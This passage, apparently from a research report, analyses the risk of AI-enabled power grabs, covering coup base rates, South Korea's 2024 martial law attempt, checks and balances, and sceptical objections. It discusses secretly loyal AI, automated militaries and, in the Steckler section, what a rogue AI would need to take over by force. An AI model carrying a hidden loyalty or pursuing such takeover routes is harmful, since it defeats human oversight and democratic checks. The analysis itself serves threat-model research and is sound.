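These base rates fit some possible plotters much better than others. The probability a forecaster assigns to a person depends on which group they put that person in, and often several groups seem reasonable. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem.

Past self-coups are the obvious cases to use in estimating how likely a head of government is to try to seize power. The estimate would differ greatly depending on whether a forecaster used all 147 of Goldsmith's cases, the 46 by elected leaders, or only the handful in rich, long-standing democracies.

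Generals have a long record of staging coups, mostly in countries unlike those that lead in AI. There is less precedent for a coup by the civilian director of a government AI project. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) reports that soldiers led most coups and civilians only a small number.

The chief executive of an AI company hardly fits any group. Like a president attempting a self-coup, he already runs the organisation he would use, but like a general, he would have to overthrow someone else's government. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) attributes most of the risk of a tiny group controlling the future to routes that involve a head of government. The figure for company leaders is lower mainly because their government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. That reduces their chance of success, and it should also discourage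 them from trying.

An attempt requires both the will and the means, and the datasets count only cases where someone had enough of each. Perhaps few American generals have attempted a coup because few wanted to, or perhaps some wanted to but knew their soldiers would refuse. Obedient military robots would change little in the first case but could greatly raise the rate of attempts in the second. Historical rates can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody has yet had an army that couldn't refuse orders.

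### How opportunity could create a motive

Some evidence suggests that whether people try to seize power depends partly on how likely they think they are to succeed. Chin and Wright assume that leaders who attempt self-coups think they have a good chance, since otherwise they wouldn't try. The dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival* supports this with a statistical model in which the expected chance of success significantly affects whether anyone attempts a coup. If so, AI that made coups easier would also make attempts more frequent, and the probabilities of the attempt and success premises would rise together.

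As a toy example, suppose a president has no special desire to be a dictator. Successfully seizing power is worth 1 point to him, and a failed attempt is worth −4. If he succeeds with probability p, an attempt is worth p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 80%. He would therefore stay within the law if his chance of success were 60%, but would be tempted if it were 90%.

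Fear of a rival lowers that threshold. Suppose the president thinks there is a 50% chance that someone else will seize power if he holds back, and that this would be as bad for him as failing. Waiting is now worth −2 points, so an attempt looks better whenever p is above 40%. The rival may reason the same way, and preparations by either would make the other's fears more reasonable. In Forethought's story, the project director who surrounds the White House first makes the AI secretly loyal to himself because he fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon.

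Plotters can also believe they are doing good. That director promises a "more rational governance structure" when he takes over. In another of Forethought's scenarios, senior officers stage a coup because they are convinced the civilian government will fatally compromise national security. Powell and Thyne note that real coup leaders almost always describe their aims in terms of democracy and freedom. Many are presumably lying, but the leaders of the 2005 coup in Mauritania did hold elections, and banned members of the military from standing. *Making Sense of South Korea’s Senseless Martial Law Declaration* argues that Yoon was drawn to conspiracy theories about election fraud and came to see martial law as a legitimate way to advance his agenda.

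AI might make good intentions more dangerous, because a leader with an obedient AI workforce would have to convince only himself that his intentions were good. In the AXRP interview, Davidson points out that leaders who want to concentrate power today need an ideology or justification that their supporters can rally behind, which limits how brazen they can be.

A leader might seize power without thinking of it as a coup. Davidson describes how Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades, became authoritarian as checks on its leader were gradually removed, with no clear moment when democracy ended. A leader could take each step for its own sake, such as to win a court case or get around a hostile legislature, and end up with unchecked power without ever deciding to seize it. For the attempt premise, it makes sense to count this as an attempt once the steps become illegitimate, whatever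 the leader calls them.

Most people could also lose power without anyone trying to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions have served people largely because they needed people's work and participation, and would stop doing so as AI replaced people. This argument doesn't depend on the attempt premise because it requires no coordinated power-seeking.

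### Why the people concerned might hold back

The strongest reason to expect restraint is that the likely plotters have much to lose. The head of a leading AI company is rich, influential and free, and could lose all of this by attempting a coup. Presidents whose self-coups fail rarely stay in office. Chin and Wright know of only one who lasted more than a year, to the end of his term: Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, who had to agree to new elections in which he wouldn't stand. GIGA, a German research institute, reports that South Korean authorities detained President Yoon six weeks after he declared martial law, and the Constitutional Court unanimously upheld his impeachment in April 2025.

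What a leader stands to lose deters him only while his position is secure. A president who is about to lose power anyway has less to protect, and around 40% of self-coup attempts in democracies aim to undermine elections or keep the winners from taking office, according to Chin and Wright. A chief executive also has less to protect when the government is about to break up his company, and the attack in Forethought's drone army story comes at that point. So the average risk over a leader's whole career could badly understate the risk in a crisis.

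Leaders can also misjudge their chances. Yoon seems to have acted without the prior support of his own party's leaders, which Chin and Wright call very unusual. Better safeguards will deter only leaders who expect them to work.

Forethought argues that if most potential plotters are opportunists, safeguards that deny them easy opportunities might prevent most attempts, even if a determined person could remove those safeguards. A chief executive who would have to dismantle an audit system, dismiss its staff and explain why has far more chances to reconsider than one who could create a secret loyalty with a single unlogged request to an obedient AI researcher. This argument is weaker for people who plan a coup from the start, but they are probably rarer.

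Forethought also hopes that leaders will agree to these protections in advance. Before anyone knows who will be in a position to seize power, even a powerful person has reason to fear that it will be somebody else. This argument weakens as the leading candidates become easier to identify, and by late 2026 the heads of three companies and two governments have good reason to think they are leading candidates. But none of them can be confident of coming first, so most of them would still benefit from a restriction that binds them all. It would also reduce the fear that tempts them to strike first.

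### How the number of people matters

A small chance that any given person tries can become a large chance that someone does. If n people are able to try, and each does so independently with probability q, then:

P(at least one tries) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| People able to try | Each has a 0.5% chance of trying | Each has a 2% chance | Each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 10% | 41% |
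| 10 | 5% | 18% | 65% |
| 20 | 10% | 33% | 88% |
| 50 | 22% | 64% | 99% |

These percentages are illustrative and cover the whole period in which a power grab is possible. The number of people has to include successors, because ten positions that each change hands once give 20 people a chance. A longer period is therefore more dangerous, even if only a few people hold such positions at any moment.

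Assuming independence is questionable, because a war or a disputed election could tempt several people at once. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a crisis in which each of ten people has a 10% chance of trying, and that otherwise none of them would. Each person's overall chance is still 2%, but the chance that at least one tries is 13%, down from 18% if their decisions were independent, because all the attempts would occur in the same crisis. Fear of rivals could raise that chance, since one person's preparations might provoke another who would otherwise have done nothing.

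If 20 people each have a 2% chance of trying to seize power, reducing each person's chance to 0.5% lowers the chance that at least one tries from 33% to about 10%. Reducing the number of people to five has the same effect. But if a government did this by restricting the best AI to five people, it might give them a larger lead over everyone else, and so a better reason to try. Requiring several people's consent for any dangerous use would be safer, because fewer people could then attempt a coup alone.

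## Whether courts, legislatures, rival firms and employees would stop an attempt

Almost everyone would object to someone using powerful AI to seize power, and that person would have to overcome their opposition. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi asked Rose Hadshar why so large a majority wouldn't win, calling this the main remaining doubt about the whole subject. Extreme power concentration would hurt both the public and most people who are powerful today, including the leaders of AI companies that fall behind. Democracies also have old institutions whose purpose is to prevent it.

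### Why power grabs usually fail in established democracies

The historical record supports Qureshi. Haggard (2025), in *Rethinking South Korea’s Failed Martial Law Declaration*, notes that military coups became rare in middle-income countries and were virtually unknown in advanced industrial ones. According to 80,000 Hours, democracies also rarely slide all the way to dictatorship. One explanation is what Asia Times calls "democratic capital", the civic and social assets a country accumulates over a long history of democracy.

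GIGA reports a consensus that a self-coup succeeds only with at least the tacit support of the security forces. Plotters in an old democracy struggle to get that support, and Singh's coordination game suggests why. Where no coup has succeeded in living memory, officers expect a coup to fail. Large protests strengthen that expectation, and soldiers who face them may get nervous and defect. Haggard argues that legislatures are also critical to checking executives who overreach.

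The number of obstacles further strengthens the objection. A plotter has to beat the legislature, the courts, the army and the public quickly, whereas the defenders may need only one of them to hold out until the others can organise. Nobody commands all these bodies, so arresting one person doesn't disable them, and they would have AI of their own. They can also learn from near misses, though the lessons don't always last. After it emerged that South Korean officers had drawn up a martial law plan during an earlier president's impeachment, the next president began to reform the security services, but Yoon later reversed those reforms.

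The low rate of coups in rich countries is more reassuring about military takeovers than about power grabs by elected leaders. Haggard points out that for the last twenty years or so, the main threat to democracy has come from elected leaders who attack it from within. They often begin with the press and civil liberties, then reduce the independence of the courts, and finally undermine elections. Haggard's most serious examples are Russia and Venezuela. Leaders who do this weaken the checks before testing them, so the low coup rate doesn't show that the checks would survive.

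### South Korea's martial law as a test

President Yoon's attempt in December 2024 tested most of these checks in a rich democracy. Planning began by March of that year, according to GIGA, and from July opposition lawmakers speculated that Yoon was choosing people for senior military posts to prepare for martial law. The preparations went ahead although warning signs were visible for months. They included sending drones into North Korea to provoke a response that would justify martial law, for which an appeals court sentenced Yoon to 23 years in prison on 4 December 2026 (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026).

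On the night he declared martial law, Yoon told special forces to stop the National Assembly from voting, but the troops arrived late. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed himself rushing to the parliament and called on citizens to defend it. The crowds that came physically confronted the soldiers. The Speaker had to climb a wall to get in. The 190 lawmakers present voted unanimously to end martial law. According to Good Authority, they included 18 of the ruling party's 108 lawmakers.

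The other checks took much longer.

| Event | Time after the declaration |
|---|---|
| Yoon withdraws martial law after the Assembly's vote | 6 hours |
| The Assembly impeaches him | 11 days |
| Investigators detain him | 6 weeks |
| The Constitutional Court removes him from office | 4 months |
| A court sentences him to life in prison for rebellion | 14 months |
| The Supreme Court confirms a first, separate prison sentence | 19 months |
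| An appeals court is due to rule on the life sentence | Almost 26 months |

Only the first of these stopped the seizure. The others could happen because the seizure had already failed, whereas a successful plotter would have controlled the people who had to carry them out. These other measures still matter because the prospect of prison may deter the next president.

Even the slower checks nearly failed. The ruling party boycotted the first impeachment vote. The Constitutional Court was three judges short, and the acting president refused to appoint replacements, and the Assembly impeached him too. Presidential guards blocked the first attempt to arrest Yoon. After a court extended his detention, his supporters stormed the courthouse.

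Sources disagree about how safe South Korea's democracy was that night. Haggard asks why it proved so resilient, while *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* concludes that it barely survived. According to GIGA, a less amateurish attempt might have worked. Yoon had put loyal men, including former pupils of his old school, in crucial commands, and his forces took the election commission's buildings. The case shows that an established democracy can defeat a president who has part of the army behind him. But it was close, and the outcome depended on soldiers arriving late and hesitating, which machines might not do.

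### Checks designed for human speed

Hadshar's reply to Qureshi starts from the idea that today's checks on power developed over centuries among people working at human speed and with human abilities. These checks include law, elections, social norms and the ordinary ways people deal with one another. Hadshar doubts that they will simply keep working once some actors can deploy vast AI workforces.

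The majority might fail to act together because events could move too fast for institutions to respond, or because people might not understand what was going on. Outsiders wouldn't know who had the best models or what deals powerful actors had struck, and some of those actors might be spreading confusion on purpose. Hadshar also observes that companies and governments already race for an advantage in AI even if racing isn't in their deeper interests, so actors who share an interest in restraint won't necessarily show it.

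Qureshi argued that very rich and influential people would surely notice that they were about to lose their influence, and would use it while they still could. Hadshar answered that they might find it hard to tell ordinary lobbying and corruption from the start of a permanent loss of power, especially during a war scare or mass unemployment. Some would also accept payoffs, which the people at the top could afford if AI made everyone with capital much richer. Hadshar agreed that people would fight "tooth and nail" if the danger were obvious and nothing else seemed more urgent, so much of the disagreement is about how visible a power grab would be.

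Whether institutions would respond in time depends on the route to power. Hadshar says the scenario in which a company secretly builds a robot army wouldn't happen without a very large and sudden lead in AI. A president could install personally loyal AI in the army without any company having a lead, because several evenly matched companies could supply it. Hadshar would expect institutions to respond in time if change continued at today's pace, but doesn't find that plausible.

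Oil provides a rough test of whether strong institutions can survive a great economic change. States that depend on oil revenue are often undemocratic, perhaps because their rulers don't need citizens' work and taxes. Norway stayed democratic, and one explanation is that its institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived. But Hadshar notes that oil supplies only about 30% of Norway's public revenue, compared with about 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. She expects AI to supply nearly all revenue eventually. Norway is therefore good evidence that strong institutions can survive moderate dependence on such revenue, but very little evidence about whether they can survive near-total dependence.

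Nora Ammann, of the British research agency ARIA, discussed these questions with Hadshar on Forethought's podcast. According to Hadshar, Ammann sees the undermining of existing checks and balances as the most important general cause of the risk. On this view, the argument depends less on a bad actor, because fast technological change can weaken checks that nobody is attacking. Hadshar includes some checks that no constitution mentions, such as the fact that money, weapons and the ability to earn a living are spread among many people, and that true statements tend to be more convincing than lies.

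### Legislatures

A legislature can check a president directly by ending a state of emergency, withholding money or removing the president from office. To check a company, it usually has to pass a law and rely on the executive to enforce it.

Lawmakers can't oppose what they don't know about. In South Korea, the National Assembly has no authority to review major defence policies or purchases independently, and many members of its defence committee are former officers with close ties to the armed forces. Weak oversight will matter more when armies buy robots, because whoever writes the specification helps to decide whom the robots obey. If development speeds up, a committee that takes a year to investigate one military system might report after the next one is already in service.

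AI could help a legislature stop an attempt. Forethought recommends building technical capacity in the legislature as well as the executive. A legislature with its own capable AI could read every government contract and follow up every unusual clause, which no human staff has time to do. But it would need AI about as good as the executive's, from a supplier that the executive couldn't pressure.

However, no analyst could have replaced the 190 lawmakers in the chamber that night. They had to enter in person, and South Korean soldiers let some of them through. Drones ordered to keep them out probably wouldn't have, so a legislature that can't meet and vote remotely would remain vulnerable even with better advice.

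### Courts

Courts can declare an order unlawful and punish whoever gave it, including a president or chief executive, but only if someone else enforces their rulings.

Breaking a legal rule may have no immediate consequences for a plotter. South Korean presidents must let the Cabinet deliberate before they declare martial law. ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that Yoon called eleven ministers to his office, where several say he simply informed them of his decision, and that he called nine others too late or not at all. The rule didn't delay him that night, but breaking it was one of the grounds for the seven-year sentence that became final in July 2026.

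American courts have also been slow to settle the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. The district court ruled six months after Hegseth announced the designation, which is quick for litigation. But if AI research accelerated as much as Cotra fears, a model could be obsolete before a court decided whether the government may use it. Courts also rule only when someone brings a case, and no one can sue over a secret loyalty that hasn't been discovered.

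Hadshar wonders how the Supreme Court will gather and analyse information in ten or twenty years. If judges and their clerks come to rely on AI, its supplier might be a party to a case or have an interest in the outcome. A subtle bias in the AI's summaries of evidence would be much harder to spot than a bribe.

The most ambitious proposal for strengthening courts is to make their rulings enforce themselves. The notes on checks and balances in *rosehadshar's shortform* describe AI systems that are trained to follow certain rules, with outsiders able to verify that they do. If a court ruled against a president's order, government AI of this kind would stop carrying it out, without police having to enforce the ruling. Hadshar warns that with perfect enforcement, the rules and the procedure for changing them would have to be much better. Anyone who captured that procedure could have their own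 rules perfectly enforced.

### Armed forces

Soldiers stop a coup mainly by not taking part. Haggard says that some lower-level commanders doubted whether Yoon's martial law orders were legal. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) argues that disobedience by lower-ranking soldiers was crucial. At the National Assembly, troops broke windows to enter but hesitated to use more force. The Korea Daily's *Martial law forces of millennials and Gen Z resist unreasonable orders* reports that one opposition aide thought they were deliberately ignoring lawmakers climbing the walls.

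Most of the soldiers' resistance was hesitation rather than open mutiny, and significant parts of the deployed units obeyed. Soldiers who delay can still change the outcome when lawmakers need only a few hours to act. That reluctance would disappear in a fully automated force. *Liberty by Design* argues that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even if ordered to, and that their commanders currently have to take that into account.

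Armies usually buy new technology slowly, and Qureshi suggests that this would give critics time to notice a bad design. Hadshar worries that an army that puts off AI for years will never develop good habits of vetting it, and that a crisis may then force it to buy everything at once. The Manhattan Project, which took only four or five years, shows how fast a military can move in a crisis.

Developers could train military AI to obey the law and refuse unlawful orders. More modestly, AI could advise the people who remain in the military. Today, a captain who suspects an order is illegal has minutes to decide and perhaps nobody to ask. An independent AI legal adviser could confirm the suspicion and tell other officers that they weren't alone, but one that secretly served the president could persuade them to obey just as quickly.

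Presidents and generals need soldiers to follow their orders, so soldiers can check them by refusing. A company's chief executive with a private drone force would not need soldiers' consent, so the army would have to defeat him militarily.

### A government facing a company

Governments can stop a company's leaders by withdrawing permits and contracts, or by arresting them. The US government can act quickly against an AI company. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models after the Commerce Department issued an export-control order, and officials didn't have to win a court case first.

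This is good evidence that the state can still compel a leading AI company to obey, but weaker evidence that it could stop a plot. Officials knew that the models existed and what they wanted Anthropic to do, whereas a plotting executive would hide both the model and the plan. Anthropic also had every reason to obey and stay in business. The order didn't test whether officials could find and shut down a system that a company was secretly running for its own purposes.

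The same episode is alarming if the president is the more likely plotter. A government that can remove the most capable AI from the market can also decide who gets it. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and an October article in Lawfare describes the arrangement as a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models. Legislators and courts can hardly judge whether officials are using this power properly if they can't see the rules.

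A company could weaken the government's control over it by becoming indispensable. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, a firm called Apex provides the security systems, data analysis and AI advisers for the council that runs American AI development. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with its main rival, the council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory, and the proposal is dropped. The president still has the legal power to stop the merger but relies on Apex's AI to judge whether that would be wise.

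The obvious remedy is for governments to have several suppliers and their own experts. Forethought also wants AI companies to report what their models can do and how they use their computing power. Large amounts of computing power used for an unexplained project would be an early sign of a plot, but officials would need the skill and independence to ask about it.

### Rival firms

A competitor with comparable AI could expose a plot, help the government defend itself, or reduce the advantage the plotter gets from AI. This check works best when the plotters lead another company, because a rival has its own business to protect and understands the technology better than most officials do.

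Competition between AI companies stops protecting the public if one company gets far enough ahead, or if several find it more profitable to cooperate. Qureshi and Hadshar agreed that a group of executives from evenly matched companies could together hold an intolerable amount of power.

Rivalry between AI companies can make it harder to stop a president. In Hadshar's scenario, a head of state wants personally loyal military AI, and one of several failures is that the many potential suppliers haven't agreed to refuse. Any company that refuses loses the contract to a more willing competitor. Anthropic ran into this problem when the Department of War turned to other vendors. A common standard, in which every major developer refused to train AI to put a leader above the law, would remove the advantage of giving way. Companies might need legislators' help to keep to it, because each would be tempted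 to defect.

AI could make such a standard easier to police if outside auditors could check each company's models without learning its commercial secrets. Forethought's proposal to share strong capabilities with several independent groups would also help, because those groups could then test a leading company's claims.

### Employees

AI companies and governments both need staff, who can leak information, refuse orders or quit. *Liberty by Design* treats this dependence as the ultimate source of human power over institutions, since an institution fails if its people leave. Employees are best placed to stop a chief executive from seizing power, because they may see a plot years before outsiders do.

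Employees showed their power most clearly in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

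The employees had defeated the board that legally controlled the company, but they did so on behalf of the chief executive, whom the board was supposed to check. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares was in doubt. The case shows how much leverage the employees had, but it doesn't show that they would use it against a popular leader. That leverage may not last, because it depended on OpenAI being unable to function without them and on another company being ready to hire them all.

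In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter shows that staff at competing companies can organise around a shared worry about where the technology is heading. But it is weak evidence of how the same people would act in a crisis, because asking a government for help is much easier than refusing to work, and signing did not require anyone to choose between a colleague's orders and the constitution.

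On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It called the matter a breach of trust and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The dismissals, it said, "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's statements to staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The Associated Press reported these details.

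Outsiders can't tell from this which account is right. Any company that holds dangerous technology needs confidentiality rules and sometimes has to enforce them, but an employer could cite the same rules to cut off an inspector's sources. Nobody has suggested that a power grab was involved. The case shows that a company can remove insiders who work with an evaluator, on grounds the public can't examine. It also shows that people who lose their jobs this way can still speak to the press.

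All three cases come from companies that needed their researchers. As AI takes over their work, fewer people will see what a company is doing, and a threat to resign will put less pressure on it. Hadshar worries that governments will lose potential objectors in the same way, without any good system for AI to report wrongdoing in their place. AI could partly replace employees as a check if developers built such a system and made sure its reports reached someone outside the chain of command. Otherwise, the few researchers left at a leading company would have to provide nearly all the protection that hundreds provide now.

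### The public

Citizens can vote a leader out, strike, or protest. Haggard gives peaceful resistance much of the credit in South Korea, and adds that disorderly protests would have made it much harder to return to democracy. In KAAL-TV's *South Korea’s democracy held after a 6-hour power play*, one commentator argues that people's ability to watch everything live on their phones mattered most.

Strikes work only while someone needs the strikers' labor. Hadshar thinks that cancelling an election would be very costly for a government today, but might do no economic damage once AI runs the economy. If machines also ran the army, armed resistance would be hopeless. The public might then have no way to put pressure on a ruler, however angry it was.

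A power grab might also leave elections in place. According to Qureshi, Hadshar thinks the most important political question might be whether elections still matter. In Hadshar's example, Americans keep voting, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies, and the candidates compete over the size of state handouts. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Voters don't resist because they are getting richer and don't see what they have lost.

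That depends on people trusting what AI tells them about the world. Qureshi doubts they would, since most users already suspect that a chatbot is biased about the company that made it. Hadshar replies that people also distrusted the internet but learned to believe parts of it, and that there may be so much AI-generated material that they can keep up only by using AI. Journalists and judges matter more here than the average voter, because everyone else relies on them to notice abuses first.

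Two developments could make the public stronger for a while. AI could make checking facts much easier, which would help people follow what the powerful are doing, although the powerful would probably have better AI for this. And if AI automates office work first, manual labour might become more valuable than ever. Hadshar sees that period as a chance to improve institutions before the public loses its leverage.

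Public opinion constrains an elected president far more than a company's chief executive, who doesn't need votes. The company still needs customers and political permission, so a boycott or the election of hostile politicians could hurt it, but only if people knew what it was planning.

### Whether the checks would fail together

In South Korea the checks worked because they helped one another. Live video brought out the crowds, the crowds got in the soldiers' way, and the delay let lawmakers in. Their vote then gave the Cabinet a legal reason to back down. If the troops had arrived on time and sealed the building, there might have been no vote, and probably no impeachment or trial. A forecaster who treated the checks as independent would have thought South Korea much safer than it was. If five independent checks each fail half the time, all five fail only about 3% of the time, but a shared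 cause of failure could bring that figure much closer to 50%.

AI would add some reasons for several checks to fail together. If the army, the courts and the newspapers all used AI from one company, a secret loyalty in that AI could weaken all three. A large lead in AI would leave rival firms, auditors and intelligence agencies behind at the same time. Hadshar, thinking through Ammann's view, found it obvious that losing one check makes the rest easier to remove. For example, if a president no longer depends on civil servants, fewer people can leak to journalists, who then publish less that judges can act on.

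An open attack on one check can also prompt the others to act, as happened when soldiers came to the parliament in Seoul. Checks are therefore most likely to fail together when the early losses draw little attention. Replacing soldiers and officials with AI could be such a loss, because each step can be legal and save money. The loss would be easier to notice if governments published whom their AI must obey and let courts and legislatures verify it.

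Which checks matter also depends on who makes the attempt. An AI company's chief executive acting alone would face a government that still has its army and police, which may be the strongest check of all. A president already runs that government, so the main obstacles would be the legislature, the courts and anyone who might refuse an order. If a president and the head of the leading AI company acted together, each would remove the other's main obstacle. The company could supply loyal AI that the president's officials would approve, and the president could restrict the company's rivals on grounds of national security. Anyone still trying to stop them would have weaker AI and little help from the police.

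## The objection that better technology does not decide who rules

Much of the case for worrying about AI-enabled power grabs rests on inferring who would rule from what machines could do. A sceptic can call this technological determinism, the view that a technology's effects on society follow from the technology itself. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, make rejecting that view one of their core premises. They argue that the effects of powerful technologies, from cars to social media, emerge from how people and technology interact, so the technology's own logic is a poor basis for predicting them.

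One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the world in 2026. They call its predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but its predictions about social effects mostly pointed the wrong way, as Kokotajlo has conceded. Coups are a social effect, so this should lower confidence in forecasts of them. It doesn't show that the effects will be mild, though. Narayanan and Kapoor think unpredictability makes AI a more serious problem for governments, which will have to react to harms that nobody foresaw.

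The objection has three versions. The first is that AI's abilities turn into power only through slow adoption. The second is that politics and institutions decide what people do with a technology. The third is that forecasters who talk of inevitable superintelligence help the companies building AI gain power.

### Slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the same two authors, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of AI methods from the development of products and from people's decisions to adopt them. Each step has its own speed limit, and the essay predicts that large economic and social effects will take decades. "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet, so the predicted change is enormous but slow. The essay presents this as the median outcome and gives no probabilities. Even if it is right, the argument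 about coups could still hold, because that argument may concern faster and less likely futures.

Slow adoption does not affect the capability premise, because AI could be capable of a soldier's work while armies still employed soldiers. It makes the control premise less likely to hold when a plotter relies on AI that is openly or secretly loyal to them, because armies or governments must first have installed that AI.

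A company with exclusive access to its own AI doesn't need anyone else to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so a company can't remove them by improving its models. Narayanan (2026) gives the example of new medicines in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers. Clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, however clever the AI that designs the drug.

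Narayanan lists several barriers to economic change: unreliable AI, the work of fitting it into existing systems, professional knowledge that models don't have, and regulation. These barriers would not all hinder a coup plotter equally. A plotter has already decided to break the law, and a head of government can legally waive many rules. A company building a new drone force needn't fit its AI into old equipment. Running a country takes a lot of unwritten knowledge, but officials who joined the plot would bring some of it.

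A plotter should worry most about AI being unreliable. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same seven tasks in ten, or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task. The second kind would be close to useless for a coup, because nobody can openly rehearse one. If a plot depends on ten tasks and AI has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all ten right is only about 35%.

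Narayanan concluded that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings and being automated. An AI force that had to improvise during a coup would need all three, though drones that followed simple orders would not need to be general-purpose.

Results since July have weakened some of these claims. The two OpenAI models that broke into the AI Security Institute's simulated network in December did so in every completed run, a consistency Narayanan had found lacking. But the network was undefended, so a failed attack would have had no consequences. Narayanan also said that AI seemed nowhere close to the great leaps of human scientific creativity, with perhaps a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, was proved with AI in November. That badly weakens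 the claim about creativity. It does less damage to Narayanan's other claim, that AI is much better at tasks where someone can verify the answer, because a proof is the clearest case of such a task. Winning over a wavering general is a different kind of task, because nobody can verify beforehand that a plan to do it will work.

The evidence on military adoption is mixed. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI platform reached 1.7 million active users, more than 42% of the defence population, in roughly six months, and that those users had built 100,000 custom agents. Adoption on that scale took far less time than decades. However, the platform had also processed 11 million documents, which is much closer to office work than to command.

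AI has also come closer to combat. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), the US military used AI in the war on Iran to combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike packages, in a campaign that hit more than 13,000 targets. War on the Rocks warns that adoption could still stay confined to a handful of early-adopter offices. That would be a failure for a country that wants a better army, but it offers little reassurance about coups, because a plotter needs thorough adoption only in a few well-placed units.

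*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that it doesn't follow that AI is normal. Narayanan partly allows for this, since the July keynote defends the framework only "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. Cotra's argument that a company could overpower nations is about that case. Narayanan would answer that self-improvement in a lab doesn't remove bottlenecks outside it, so the disagreement comes down to whether the company could build enough weapons before anyone stopped it.

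### How hard it is to seize an army

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, makes the most detailed version of this argument about military force, though it is about AI takeover. Steckler argues that rogue AI could overthrow a government by force only if it wanted to, it was physically capable of defeating or deterring armies, and people were careless enough to give it the power. It could take over existing weapons, build its own, or get the armed forces to stand down. Steckler doesn't think any single obstacle is insurmountable, but thinks that together they make the worst scenarios improbable.

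The US military has over 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Its equipment is generally guarded, disconnected from the internet and operated by people. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says that AI agents in total control of the internet and the power grid could have disabled almost none of it. Most "AI-enabled" drones in service have human pilots, and people still have to switch them on or load them onto catapults.

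Replacing all this would be slow. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. An earlier paper, Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), identifies eight bottlenecks the military would have to overcome. AI's progress in hacking this year doesn't weaken the point much, because hackers can't easily reach a helicopter that isn't on a network.

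These obstacles would protect a country less against its own leaders than against a rogue AI. Human plotters already want power, so the first of Steckler's conditions is no longer needed. A president doesn't have to capture the equipment, because the people who guard and operate it already take the president's orders, and they protect the country only if they refuse. Getting soldiers to stand down would also be far easier for a commander-in-chief, who can order it, than for a rogue AI. Officials might well give an elected president control of an arsenal that they would never knowingly give to a machine with its own aims.

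The army's size also matters less in a coup. The 2 million troops are an obstacle to anyone who has to defeat the whole army, but a coup can succeed with a few battalions if the rest stay out of it, and troops stationed in about 80 countries and territories are far from the capital.

Steckler's argument applies much better to the chief executive of an AI company than to a president, because the chief executive can't give the army orders. He or she would have to hack equipment that is mostly offline, build an arsenal, or frighten the government into giving in, which is nearly the position of a rogue AI. The argument therefore makes the success premise much less likely for a chief executive. For a president, it mainly shows that the army still needs people who could refuse orders. That is good evidence against a fully automated coup in the near future, but not evidence that those people would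 refuse.

### What AI has done for autocrats

Autocracies are a good place to test whether politics matters more than technology, because their rulers have used AI against their own citizens for years. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, by Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian, describes how China's pandemic "Health Code" gave each person a green, yellow or red status that could determine whether they were allowed to travel or leave home. In 2022, when depositors in Henan province wanted to protest about failing rural banks, local officials reportedly turned their codes red to keep them from travelling.

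This showed everyone that officials could use the code for political ends. Anger at arbitrary restrictions built up, and that November people in several cities protested with blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to ban. On 7 December the government announced its broadest relaxation of the rules. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings between tight control and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

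They argue that better AI won't solve the underlying problem. People learn which signals a system detects and stop sending them, for example by leaving their phones at home. Local officials hide unrest when their superiors want stability, and exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance. Replacing those officials with AI might prevent this misreporting, though private vendors also have reasons to overstate how well their systems work.

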